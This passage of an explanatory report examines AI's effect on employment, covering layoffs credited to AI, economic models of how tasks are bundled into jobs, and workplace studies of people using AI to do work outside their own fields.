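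This history is good evidence that making programming easier need not shrink the profession, but weaker evidence that people in other jobs never took over programming work. Analysts learned to query databases, and accountants built spreadsheets that would once have required a programmer. Demand for software may have grown faster than amateurs could meet it. The older languages also required users to work out every step of a program, whereas a coding agent can plan the steps and correct many of its own mistakes.

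The lawyer may notice and fix a mistake made by the contract sorter, but a law firm that sells the same program to clients needs someone who understands how it fails. Absorption therefore seems most likely for small internal tools, many of which no one would have paid an engineer to build. The historical reply is also less useful for marketing and recruiting, where many small businesses already manage without a specialist.

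Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the disagreement may be partly semantic, since future software work will combine software skills, AI skills and knowledge of the field the software serves. But it matters to an engineer looking for work whether employers fill those roles with, for example, engineers who learn law or lawyers who learn to direct coding agents.

### Employers who credit AI for smaller teams

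Several employers say the change has already begun. In February 2026, Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it was laying off over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Block's shares rose more than 20 percent before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026).

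Block also had other reasons to cut jobs. Its headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic, and Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that it had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. A data scientist who was offered a 75 percent raise to stay and turned it down said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. But the finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that the cuts were not about bloat.

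Fortune also reported that gross profit per employee would double from about $1 million in 2025 to $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Much of that increase would come from the cuts, because reducing headcount from 10,000 to 6,000 would raise the figure to about $1.7 million even if gross profit stayed the same. Several years of growing gross profit, with the remaining staff still able to maintain Block's products, would be better evidence of what AI contributed.

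Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April, including 16 percent of its full-time staff, and closed more than 300 unfilled posts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason. But in his memo to staff, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (2026), Spiegel first said that the company needed to become profitable and would save more than $500 million a year. He then said that AI would help the remaining staff, and that "small squads" using it had already made progress on several projects. An activist investor had publicly recommended cutting about 1,000 roles, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Snap probably wanted the savings anyway, and AI may have persuaded its managers that they could cut so many people without abandoning the work.

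Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it is making for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor found signs of this in every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they examined. They also cite a survey in which 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better to stakeholders than financial trouble.

Other companies seem to be acting on what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, report on a global survey of more than 1,000 executives. Of these, 21 percent said their companies had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent reported smaller ones. Only 2 percent reported large cuts because of AI already in use, though that figure leaves out companies that made smaller cuts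 for the same reason.

A company that sincerely expects AI to do the work is not using it as a pretext for job cuts, although the survey is often taken as evidence of AI washing. Its employees lose their jobs because of AI even if the expectation turns out to be wrong. But if it is wrong, the company may have to hire again, so these cuts are weak evidence of how many workers a company needs once it has reorganised around AI.

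There is little evidence so far that these expectations were right. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80 percent reported workforce reductions, but the reductions were not associated with higher returns. Tom's Hardware cites research by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in which 53 percent of chief executives said it was too early to judge the return on AI, up from 41 percent a year earlier. The same research found that 67 percent of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI. These companies have had little chance to learn whether one person can permanently do the work of three.

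Since March 2025, New York state has required companies to say in their mandatory mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation contributed. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said it did, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Companies may underreport AI's role to the state to avoid unwelcome attention, and they may exaggerate it to investors, so the true share probably lies between what they report to each.

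Employers continued to attribute job cuts to AI in the second half of 2026. In August, IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) linked the layoffs at the software company to its chief executive's remark that "I need less heads". By late November, technology companies had cut more than 226,000 jobs that year. Sandle (2026), in *AI revolution comes at a human cost*, cites research connecting almost half of them to AI adoption and investment. Adoption and investment are different causes, since a company that dismisses people to pay for data centres has not necessarily found a way to do their work without them. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that AI-related cuts in the United States also rose in consumer goods and insurance in November.

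Meta is the clearest case of an employer planning smaller teams. Drawing on reporting by Reuters, Klaric (2026) writes in *The Pulse* that Meta's leaders decided to cut team sizes by 60 percent because of AI, before Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. An internal plan is less likely to be AI washing than a letter to shareholders, so the leaders probably did believe that much smaller teams could work, though they never tested this. Even if they had cut teams from ten people to four, Meta could have kept all its staff by running two and a half times as many teams.

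Layoffs may also be a poor measure of AI's effect on employment because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, companies can shrink within a few years just by not replacing people who leave. If so, the nearly empty New York filings are weak evidence on whether AI is reducing employment. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* describes a later report by Davenport and Srinivasan in which 90 percent of organisations had already reduced or frozen hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity.

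## The view that the outcome depends on how tasks are tied together

Merging jobs saves coordination time but is not always worthwhile. In 1992 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy described the division of labour as a trade-off between the skill specialists gain and the difficulty of coordinating them. Chin and colleagues trace several recent models of AI and jobs to this idea. AI can speed up the work, make coordination easier, or both, so it may broaden one job and narrow another.

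Economists who start from this trade-off expect the outcome to vary by occupation. In their models, it depends a lot on how hard it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job.

### One feature, built two ways

Suppose a new software feature needs 10 hours of front-end work and 10 hours of back-end work. Two specialists spend another 4 hours in total on the hand-off, so the feature takes 24 hours. A single engineer avoids the hand-off but is slower outside their own field, needing 10 hours for one half and 16 for the other, or 26 in all, so the company uses the specialists.

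Now suppose AI cuts the time for every task by 40 percent but doesn't shorten the hand-off. The specialists need 16 hours and the single engineer needs 15.6, so the company gives the whole feature to one person. The job has broadened even though AI helped equally with familiar and unfamiliar work. The hand-off still takes 4 hours, which is now a quarter of the specialists' time instead of a sixth.

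Hours per feature have fallen by 35 percent, from 24 to 15.6. Total hours hold steady only if the company builds about 54 percent more features, which requires a price elasticity of demand of at least one even if buyers receive the whole saving. Merging the jobs accounts for only 0.4 of the 8.4 hours saved. The other 8 come from faster work, since specialists with AI would have needed 16 hours. Engineers who lose work in this example would have lost nearly all of it even if their jobs had stayed narrow.

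Merging matters more as AI improves. The table continues the example, still with a four-hour hand-off. The fourth column shows how much more per hour the company could pay the single engineer before specialists became cheaper.

| Time AI saves on each task | Hours, two specialists | Hours, one engineer | Highest affordable pay premium | Extra features needed to keep total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
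| None | 24 | 26 | None | None |
| 40% | 16 | 15.6 | 3% | 54% |
| 60% | 12 | 10.4 | 15% | 131% |
| 80% | 8 | 5.2 | 54% | 362% |

Better AI makes it easier to pay engineers with broader jobs well, and it also increases the amount of extra work needed to keep everyone employed.

The result depends heavily on how long the hand-off takes. With the 40 percent saving, specialists regain their advantage if AI shortens the hand-off by more than a tenth, to under 3.6 hours. It might do that just by summarising the back-end changes for the person who builds the interface. If AI always shortened the hand-off by the same proportion as the other work, specialists would keep their advantage however good AI became.

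### Chains of work with one check at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, who also worked on the GitHub study of releases, and four co-authors, models the trade-off in detail. In the model, production is a series of steps that a company must complete in a fixed order. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. In what the researchers call a chain, AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, run the analysis and draft a report, and then check only the report.

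A chain succeeds only if AI gets every step right, and otherwise the person has to start it again. If failures are independent, the average human time is:

human time for a chain = time to check the last step ÷ (chance of success at the first step × chance at the second × …)

One of the paper's examples has three steps. Its times have no units but can be read as minutes.

| Step | Done by hand | Prompting and checking AI once | AI's chance of success |
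|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, for a total of about 35 minutes. If AI does all three and the person checks only at the end, the work takes about 16 minutes on average, even though AI needs almost four attempts. Although the person is better than AI at the second step, doing it by hand would break the chain, and someone would also have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking the first step.

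A task can therefore be worth giving to AI, even if AI does it badly, because of the tasks on either side. The order of the work matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps and poor at the other two. If the good and poor steps alternate, the company does best to use no AI. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both and a person checks once. The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand research, slides and examples to AI together while preparing, but a tutor does similar work in short bursts between exchanges with the student. An exposure score that only counts tasks would be the same for both jobs.

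In the model, a person always notices when a chain has failed, and checking three steps' work takes no longer than checking one. The researchers say a modest amount of extra checking time per step would not change the logic. Missed errors seem a more serious problem, because a faulty database query can produce a convincing report. If the data scientist has to recheck the query, she loses much of the time the chain saved.

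### When the company redraws the jobs

In the short run, the model keeps each job's boundaries and wage fixed. In the long run, the company chooses those too, and the cost of a job per unit of output is:

labour cost = (total skill the job's tasks require) × (time for the tasks + hand-off time)

The company pays for all of a worker's skills, even when only some are in use. The researchers give the example of a professor who is paid a professor's wage while wiping the board. The university could hire someone cheaper to do it, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found them and explained what to do. Hand-offs are easier after a finished piece of work, such as a design or a signed-off specification, than partway through, when the next person has to reconstruct what came before. Companies should therefore merge jobs where the hand-off is awkward and keep them separate where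 it is easy.

AI can favour either merging tasks into one job or splitting them between workers. If it reduces the skill or time that tasks need, less of a broad worker's expensive skill sits idle, which favours merging. But less skilled workers also cost less during hand-offs, and AI can help with the hand-offs. Both effects favour splitting. The current version, from October 2026, concludes that the theory does not predict whether jobs will broaden.

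The February version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* suggested that AI would broaden jobs. It described "tent-pole" tasks, which are short and highly skilled and sit next to long, easy ones. Combining them in one job is wasteful because an expert then spends most of the day on easy work. If AI made the tasks more alike in skill and length, there would be less waste and companies would specialise less. But this prediction assumed that AI left hand-off costs unchanged. It no longer held once the researchers allowed AI to reduce those costs too, much as the single engineer's narrow advantage disappears in the feature example.

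The formula probably overstates the cost of merging jobs because it adds skills together. It assumes that an engineer who can do both front-end and back-end work would earn the sum of the two specialists' hourly wages. In the feature example, that would double the cost of each hour, and merging would not pay even if AI saved 80 percent of the time on every task. The researchers acknowledge that real skills overlap and say they add them up to keep the mathematics simple. Front-end and back-end programming overlap a good deal, so the formula fits software less well than it fits, say, a clinic deciding whether its doctor should also do the accounts.

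Long chains are worthwhile only once AI is reliable enough, so a company may change little for years and then reorganise suddenly. Reliability here is AI's chance of completing a task of standard difficulty. One example in the February version has an hour of expert work that is difficult for AI, followed by four hours of easier work. The expert also spends an hour on the hand-off. The table treats the example's skill levels as wages of $50 and $20 an hour.

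| AI reliability | Cheapest arrangement | Expert's hours | Other worker's hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | No AI, two jobs | 2 | 4 | $180 |
| 76% | AI does the easier work, two jobs | 2 | 1.3 | $126 |
| 78% | AI does everything, one job | 0 | 5.7 | $114 |
| 90% | AI does everything, one job | 0 | 2.1 | $42 |
| 100% | AI does everything, one job | 0 | 1 | $20 |

When AI reliability reaches about 77 percent, the company drops the expert and has the cheaper worker oversee the whole product. That worker's job is now broader but requires no more skill, because AI does the expert step and nobody checks it separately. Total hours rise from 3.3 to 5.7 because the chain often fails and the worker has to run it again. Hours fall below 3.3 only as AI improves further. A study done just after the switch could therefore find more hours of work and lower hourly pay, while one done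 a few years later could find fewer hours and lower hourly pay.

These numbers come from an example designed to show a sudden change, so they aren't evidence of how common such changes will be. The model calculates only the cheapest way to produce one unit of output, but total employment also depends on how many units customers buy.

### How often AI works in chains

The researchers tested only the short-run part of the model, because companies have had little time to redraw jobs around AI. They had a language model put about 18,000 tasks from more than 850 American occupations in the order people would normally do them within each occupation. They then used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people were giving to AI. These tasks came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. Comparing similar tasks in different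 occupations, they found that AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it.

They also expected AI to do less where the suitable tasks were scattered. They found no clear effect across occupations, although they had reported one in the February version. They did find the effect in 525 business processes, such as procurement, where practitioners had recorded the order of the work. That order is more trustworthy than the one for occupations, but the researchers had to guess whether AI did each step by matching it to a similar occupational task, and many steps had no match.

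These are all correlations. They support the idea that neighbouring tasks matter, but the average run was 1.45 tasks, so more than half the runs were a single task with no unchecked step. The conversation data were published in 2025, and today's coding agents probably run much longer chains. The tests also don't measure whether companies merge jobs as a result.

### Pay that follows the hardest task

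In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) assumes that a job's wage depends on the task that needs the most expertise, whereas in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* every extra skill raises the wage. Under Gans's assumption, a back-end engineer would get no raise for taking on interface work of equal or lower difficulty, because the hardest part of the job would not change, but would get one for taking on architecture. Andrew Ng's prediction of higher pay would therefore hold for developers who move into senior work, but not for those who only cover more of the product.

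In Gans's model, giving easy tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to reconstruct the earlier work. Suppose a recruiter earns $60 an hour, a coordinator earns $24, and arranging a panel interview takes half an hour. The recruiter can do it for $30. The coordinator would cost $36, because the half hour of arranging costs $12 and finding out who should meet the candidate and why takes another hour, which costs $24. The recruiter therefore keeps the task. If an AI summary of the candidate's file cuts that hour to 15 minutes, the coordinator's total falls to $18 and the company splits the job, even though AI does none of the arranging.

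When AI automates a task in the middle of a job, the effect depends on whether the person operating the tool needs to know the background. Some tools have a standardised interface: they accept a request in a fixed form and return a result anyone can use. The tasks before and after the automated one then no longer need the same person, and the job splits. Other tools need an informed operator. For example, a program that drafts messages to candidates may be useful only to someone who has spoken to the hiring manager, so that person keeps the surrounding tasks and may take on more. Gans derives this widening for jobs in the middle of the ladder, and only while the number of separate jobs stays the same.

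Gans also finds that gradual changes in technology can move a lot of work between jobs while saving companies very little money. At the boundary between two jobs, either worker can do the next task at about the same cost, so reassigning it saves little. In the feature example, too, merging the two jobs saved only 0.4 of an hour. A surge in advertisements for broad roles could therefore come with almost no saving in labour. Larger changes come when companies adopt tools with standardised interfaces or when a whole job appears or disappears.

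One of those larger changes is that a senior job can survive while the junior one below it disappears, because tight links between tasks protect only the worker who does all of them. Suppose a senior engineer decides how a program should work and a junior engineer writes the routine parts. The senior tasks are hard to separate from one another, so the senior engineer keeps all of them and directs an AI agent to write the routine code. The junior engineer has no other tasks and loses the job. Employment halves, and average pay rises because only the higher-paid engineer remains. The senior engineer doesn't get a raise, because the hardest task in the job is the same as before.

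Senior jobs can also narrow. In his non-technical essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could have one doctor both advise colleagues and oversee the AI, or it could give the oversight to a separate specialist. He thinks job boundaries in software may move quickly as companies separate oversight, dealings with clients and technical execution. If he is right, some engineers' jobs will become narrower, contrary to what enthusiasts for the full-stack engineer expect.

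In Gans's view, the number of jobs depends on demand, which might also grow for reasons other than lower prices. In work with Avi Goldfarb, he models products that are only as good as their weakest part. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents can spend more time on strategy, and better advice may attract clients who would not have come for a lower fee alone. This increases demand only where extra attention improves the result, which seems more plausible for a product launch than for scheduling interviews.

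These results are theoretical, and much of the evidence is missing. In his essay, Gans asks for records of how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and data on vacancies for new specialist roles. In the first version of the paper, published in May 2026, he also warned that wage studies can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong if researchers assume that jobs keep their old tasks. A worker's pay might fall because AI does part of the old job, or rise because the employer has built a new job around a skill that used to earn nothing.

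### Weak bundles and strong ones

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can assist with one of them while a person remains responsible for both, or it can do that task alone and leave the person with the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak, AI does its task alone and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and the person keeps both tasks and does the job better with AI's help.

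In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano describes three factors that make a bundle of tasks strong. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer may call about a simple bug but have a much harder problem with their account, so a company that sent easy calls to AI and hard ones to people would constantly be switching between them. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that the coordination cost "would be too high". The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a radiologist who has met the patient reads the scan more accurately. The third is that it may be hard to tell who caused a bad result. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators still want someone to hold responsible.

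By these criteria, interview scheduling looks fairly loosely tied to the rest of a recruiter's job, since the requests are predictable and mistakes are easy to trace. Finding the cause of a fault in a large program looks much more tightly tied to the rest of an engineer's work. But the criteria give no scale or threshold, so two economists could easily classify the same job differently.

Garicano's main historical example is the travel agent. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the agent, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect lower-paid agents leaving. Because the occupation contained both kinds of work, someone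 judging the job as a whole in 1995 could reasonably have called it strong or weak.

He also compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on, while clerks mostly record transactions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow 5 percent for accountants and fall 6 percent for clerks through 2034. These projections fit the theory but cannot confirm its prediction, because they are also forecasts.

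A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it doesn't determine how many people the employer needs. In the feature example, one engineer keeps every task, but each feature still takes 35 percent fewer hours. Garicano writes that an entrepreneur with AI might run a company that used to require a team, and that the entrepreneur would not be displaced. The rest of the team would be displaced in that case. If demand is inelastic, employment can therefore fall in strong bundles as well as weak ones.

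The model is of little use for studying broadening, because its single job can only narrow or stay whole. In the essay's example of how a strong bundle might grow, a nurse practitioner uses AI to handle cases that used to need a doctor. Whether that adds to employment depends on how many patients would otherwise have gone untreated.

At a Princeton seminar in July, Garicano said the real threat to workers was unbundling rather than automation. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argued that if coordination becomes easy, AI will take over more tasks and leave workers with so little of their original jobs that many other people could do them, causing pay to collapse. Autor and Thompson describe the same easier entry into jobs, but through a different mechanism.

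Easier hand-offs among people may affect jobs differently from easier hand-offs between people and AI. A company can keep its specialists if people can easily pass work to each other, but the work may leave human jobs altogether if they can pass it to AI without explaining much or checking every step. Jobs should broaden most where AI is easy to direct but briefing colleagues is still slow, which may describe a lot of software work at present. If AI learns to brief colleagues as well, those broad jobs could split again. None of the models predicts which kind of hand-off will get easier faster, and according to the summary of Garicano's talk, there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

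### Winners and losers in the same job

AI may also affect two people in the same occupation very differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers who are better at some of their tasks than at others but have to do all of them. When AI takes over a task, they spend more time on the rest. People who were unusually good at the automated task lose their advantage, and people it held back gain.

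Suppose a job is half drafting documents and half dealing with clients, and pay equals a worker's average skill at the two. AI then takes over the drafting.

| Worker | Skill at drafting | Skill with clients | Pay in this job before | Pay in this job after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafter | 120 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Good with clients | 80 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Outsider | 50 | 130 | 90 | 130 |

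At first, the outsider works elsewhere for 95. Once drafting no longer matters, the outsider enters the occupation and earns 130, while the good drafter leaves for a job that pays 90. Average pay in the occupation rises from 100 to 125, so a study of occupational averages would show a large raise, even though one of the two original workers took a 10 percent cut.

To estimate how much this matters, Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 tasks into 38 types and used a language model to judge how much time workers in each occupation spend on each type. Workers spend more than half their time on a single type in only 2 percent of occupations, so most jobs are mixtures. Freund and Mann then inferred people's skills from pay and job changes in a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates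 how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write.

Finally, they projected what would happen if language models automated the most exposed tasks, which mostly involve processing information. In the projection, office workers who excelled at those tasks left for other occupations and earned less, while colleagues who were better at coordination and customer service stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved in from other occupations. Average pay rose in the most exposed occupations, largely because the people in them had changed.

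The paper estimates skills from real wages, but it projects the effects of AI from exposure scores and does not follow workers who have lost tasks to AI. The 2025 version also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out the lower prices and extra sales that might create jobs, and it cannot show whether total employment rises or falls. In a newer version, Freund and Mann use a general-equilibrium model, in which prices and wages across the economy adjust to each other.

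In their model, jobs lose tasks but never gain tasks from other occupations, so it does not cover broadening directly, though the same reasoning should still apply. If a company adds interface design to every back-end engineer's job, an engineer who is good at design becomes more valuable, and one who is excellent with databases but poor at design becomes less valuable, even if engineers' average pay does not change.

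## How far workers with AI can do work outside their own field

The optimists, the pessimists and the economists who study how tasks fit together all assume that AI lets people do work outside their own field. If a back-end engineer with AI still can't build a usable interface, the company can't merge the back-end and front-end jobs and has no reason to pay the engineer more. Researchers now have plenty of data on how often people attempt work from other fields, but much less on whether the results are good enough to use.

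### Other people's tasks in ChatGPT messages

OpenAI calls it "task crossover" when workers use AI for tasks historically tied to another occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026) measured this in *Work at the Frontier* by analysing a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages that people in the United States sent to ChatGPT. The senders worked in eight fields, including engineering, marketing and human resources, and had stated their role on a ChatGPT Business account.

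A language model matched each message to the closest activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Chin and Richmond then compared that activity with the sender's own field.

| Type of message | What it concerns | Share of all work messages | Share without generic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Work common to most fields, such as writing emails | 61.5% | Excluded |
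| Within occupation | Work tied to the sender's own field | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Cross-occupation | Work tied to another field | 16.8% | 43.5% |

The 43.5 percent figure excludes most requests. Only about one in six of all work messages involved a task outside the user's own occupation.

The results also depend on how each field is defined. Chin and Richmond counted an activity as part of someone's field if O*NET linked it to that field, or if its description closely resembled that of a linked activity. A stricter test of resemblance would have produced more crossovers. For some comparisons, they used another method that assigns each activity to one occupation, even when several fields share it. Under that method, 35.2 percent of designers' messages crossed a boundary, whereas no field exceeded 30 percent under the first.

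Crossover was most common among customer experience staff, at 77 percent of their occupation-specific messages, followed by designers at 75 percent, human resources staff at 69 percent and marketers at 53 percent. It was below half for engineers. People in other fields attempted marketing tasks most often. These tasks made up 8.9 percent of messages from other fields on average, compared with 7.4 percent for engineering tasks and 1.7 percent for design tasks. Marketers may therefore be taking on work from other fields while also seeing more of their own work done by non-marketers.

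Some of this crossover replaces only a small part of a specialist's work. In every field outside engineering, fixing problems with computer applications was among the three most common engineering tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT why a program keeps crashing has probably avoided a call to the help desk, but has not done a software engineer's job. Discussing products with customers accounted for 71 percent of the marketers' messages that matched customer experience work, and marketers presumably did this long before ChatGPT. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

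Counting messages can also overstate how much work people finish outside their own occupation. Suppose a marketer writes eight advertisements with one message each, then sends twelve messages about a broken web page and gives up. Sixty percent of the messages concern another occupation, but all the finished work is marketing. Chin and Richmond did not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether a specialist checked it. They say the study does not estimate AI's effect on employment or productivity.

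Among people who sent a typical number of messages, the crossover share was 18.9 percent in workspaces with two to five accounts and 16.3 percent in those with more than a hundred. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to ask. If so, the business would otherwise have skipped some of their crossover work or hired a freelancer for it, so that work takes no tasks from colleagues. The difference is small, though, and the heaviest users showed no steady pattern.

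OpenAI sells ChatGPT and benefits if employers believe it lets their staff do more kinds of work. Outside researchers can't easily check how OpenAI's model classified private messages. The cautions in the study make it more credible, but they also mean it is mainly evidence of what people attempt.

### Full-stack engineers and designers who code

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Engineers said they were becoming more "full-stack". One back-end engineer surprised the designers by building a complex interface, and told them "I just prompted it". Another said that building, scheduling meetings and revising used to take a couple of weeks but could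 now be done in a couple of hours with colleagues there to comment, which saves hand-off time as well as programming time.

The change looks less dramatic in the transcripts. Front-end development made up only 7.5 percent of Claude Code use even in the team that did the most of it. This is a rough check, because the categories describe the type of task and not whether it was new to the person. But the figure is more consistent with researchers building an occasional chart or interface for themselves than with a company merging its front-end jobs into other roles.

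Staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work. Since they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, the new work came to about 16 percent of all their work. It included data dashboards, documentation and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. Much of it may have been within people's own fields, so the 27 percent does not measure how far their jobs broadened.

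Engineers readily gave Claude unfamiliar work if it was simple or easy to check. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way". Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. Several engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise the AI, because they no longer learned how a system worked by struggling to fix it. Someone who enters a new field through AI may never acquire those skills.

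Anthropic asked its own employees about its own product, and their answers were not anonymous. Those most interested in Claude were probably also the most likely to reply. Anthropic itself cites research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. The best models staff had at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the share of work employees can delegate has very likely grown since.

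*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) found similar broadening at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Product managers and designers began writing code, and the company's researchers took on engineering tasks. The company provided AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Ranganathan and Ye are at the Berkeley Haas School of Business and did not work for the company. From April to December 2025, they observed its staff two days a week, followed internal messages and carried out more than 40 interviews.

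This made extra work for the engineers, who coached their colleagues, reviewed and corrected their code, and finished their incomplete changes. Much of this work happened in chat messages or short conversations at someone's desk, so a company that tracked only formal code reviews would have missed it.

The hidden work matters because it can use up the time the engineer would save. Suppose an engineer would need five hours to build a small feature. A designer builds it with AI in four hours, and the engineer spends two hours correcting it. The company uses six hours of work instead of five, but the engineer saves three. That may be worthwhile if engineers are scarce and designers have time to spare. If the corrections take five hours, the engineer saves no time and the company has used four extra hours of the designer's time.

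Ranganathan and Ye also report that employees absorbed work that might previously have justified hiring someone. This is the closest any of these workplace studies comes to showing that broader jobs reduce the need for workers. But Ranganathan and Ye don't say how many people the company would otherwise have hired, and employees did some of the extra work by working longer hours. They prompted AI at lunch, in meetings and in the evening, and several felt busier. If they later cut back, or burn out as the researchers fear, the company may have to hire after all. The results are preliminary and come from one company.

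A larger survey had similar results, although the company behind it sells workplace software. Atlassian (2026) questioned 1,000 American office workers in May and June, and 92 percent said their responsibilities had grown beyond their original job description in the past year. The heaviest AI users were about twice as likely to use AI for specialised tasks without consulting an expert. The survey does not show that AI caused the expansion, because people whose jobs are already expanding may turn to AI to cope. A figure as high as 92 percent also suggests that many respondents were simply given more work.

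### Outlines and articles at IG Group

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology company, that tested whether people with AI could match specialists in another field. It compared employees whose usual work was closer to or further from writing articles for the company's website. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists who did not, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

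Each participant planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools, and IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. The average scores below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
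| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

Without AI, both groups of outsiders scored about 0.8 points below the web analysts on outlines. They caught up when they used AI, and the marketers also wrote articles about as good as the analysts'. The technologists' articles were still nearly 0.6 points behind. AI had almost no effect on their article score, which was 3.42 without it. Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, but the effect is close to zero either way. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI stops closing the gap.

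AI may still have saved the technologists time. Across all participants, it cut the average time for an outline from 63 minutes to 23, and for an article from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much as everyone else, AI let them write articles of the same quality in about a quarter of the time. Those articles might be good enough for an internal announcement. For the public website, a web analyst with AI is probably just as quick and writes a better article, so IG would have little reason to give the job to a developer unless explaining the subject to the analyst took a long time.

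In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report interviews suggesting that the technologists did badly because they treated the article like technical documentation. They cut it below the best length for search engines and removed phrases inviting readers to act, because they did not see what these were for. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. The marketers had never written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like and could improve the AI's draft.

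If the technologists' edits made the drafts worse, IG might have done better to publish some drafts unedited. Scores for unedited drafts would show how much of the gap came from the AI and how much from the people using it. This matters for predicting the effect of better AI, because a better model writes better drafts but people can still delete the useful parts.

The experiment is weak evidence that marketers fully matched the web analysts, because the groups were small and included only 12 analysts. If half of the analysts had AI, one of those six scoring a point lower would have reduced the six's average by 0.17, about four times the gap between analysts and marketers. The poor result for technologists is a little more reliable because there were 40 of them, but it still comes from one kind of article at one company, graded by that company's executives. IG's AI team also helped design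 the experiment, which dates from 2024 and used tools that are now old.

Candelon and Bojinov conclude that AI can help people move between neighbouring jobs but not distant ones. Most of the broader roles in software, marketing and recruiting combine neighbouring jobs. A back-end engineer who starts building interfaces already understands how programs work, and a recruiter who starts searching for candidates already knows what a good one looks like. The experiment is therefore more encouraging for full-stack engineers and full-cycle recruiters than for Andrew Ng's engineers who double as marketers. It also raises doubts about part of his full-stack marketer's job, because analysing data may be as far from a copywriter's experience as marketing is from a developer's.

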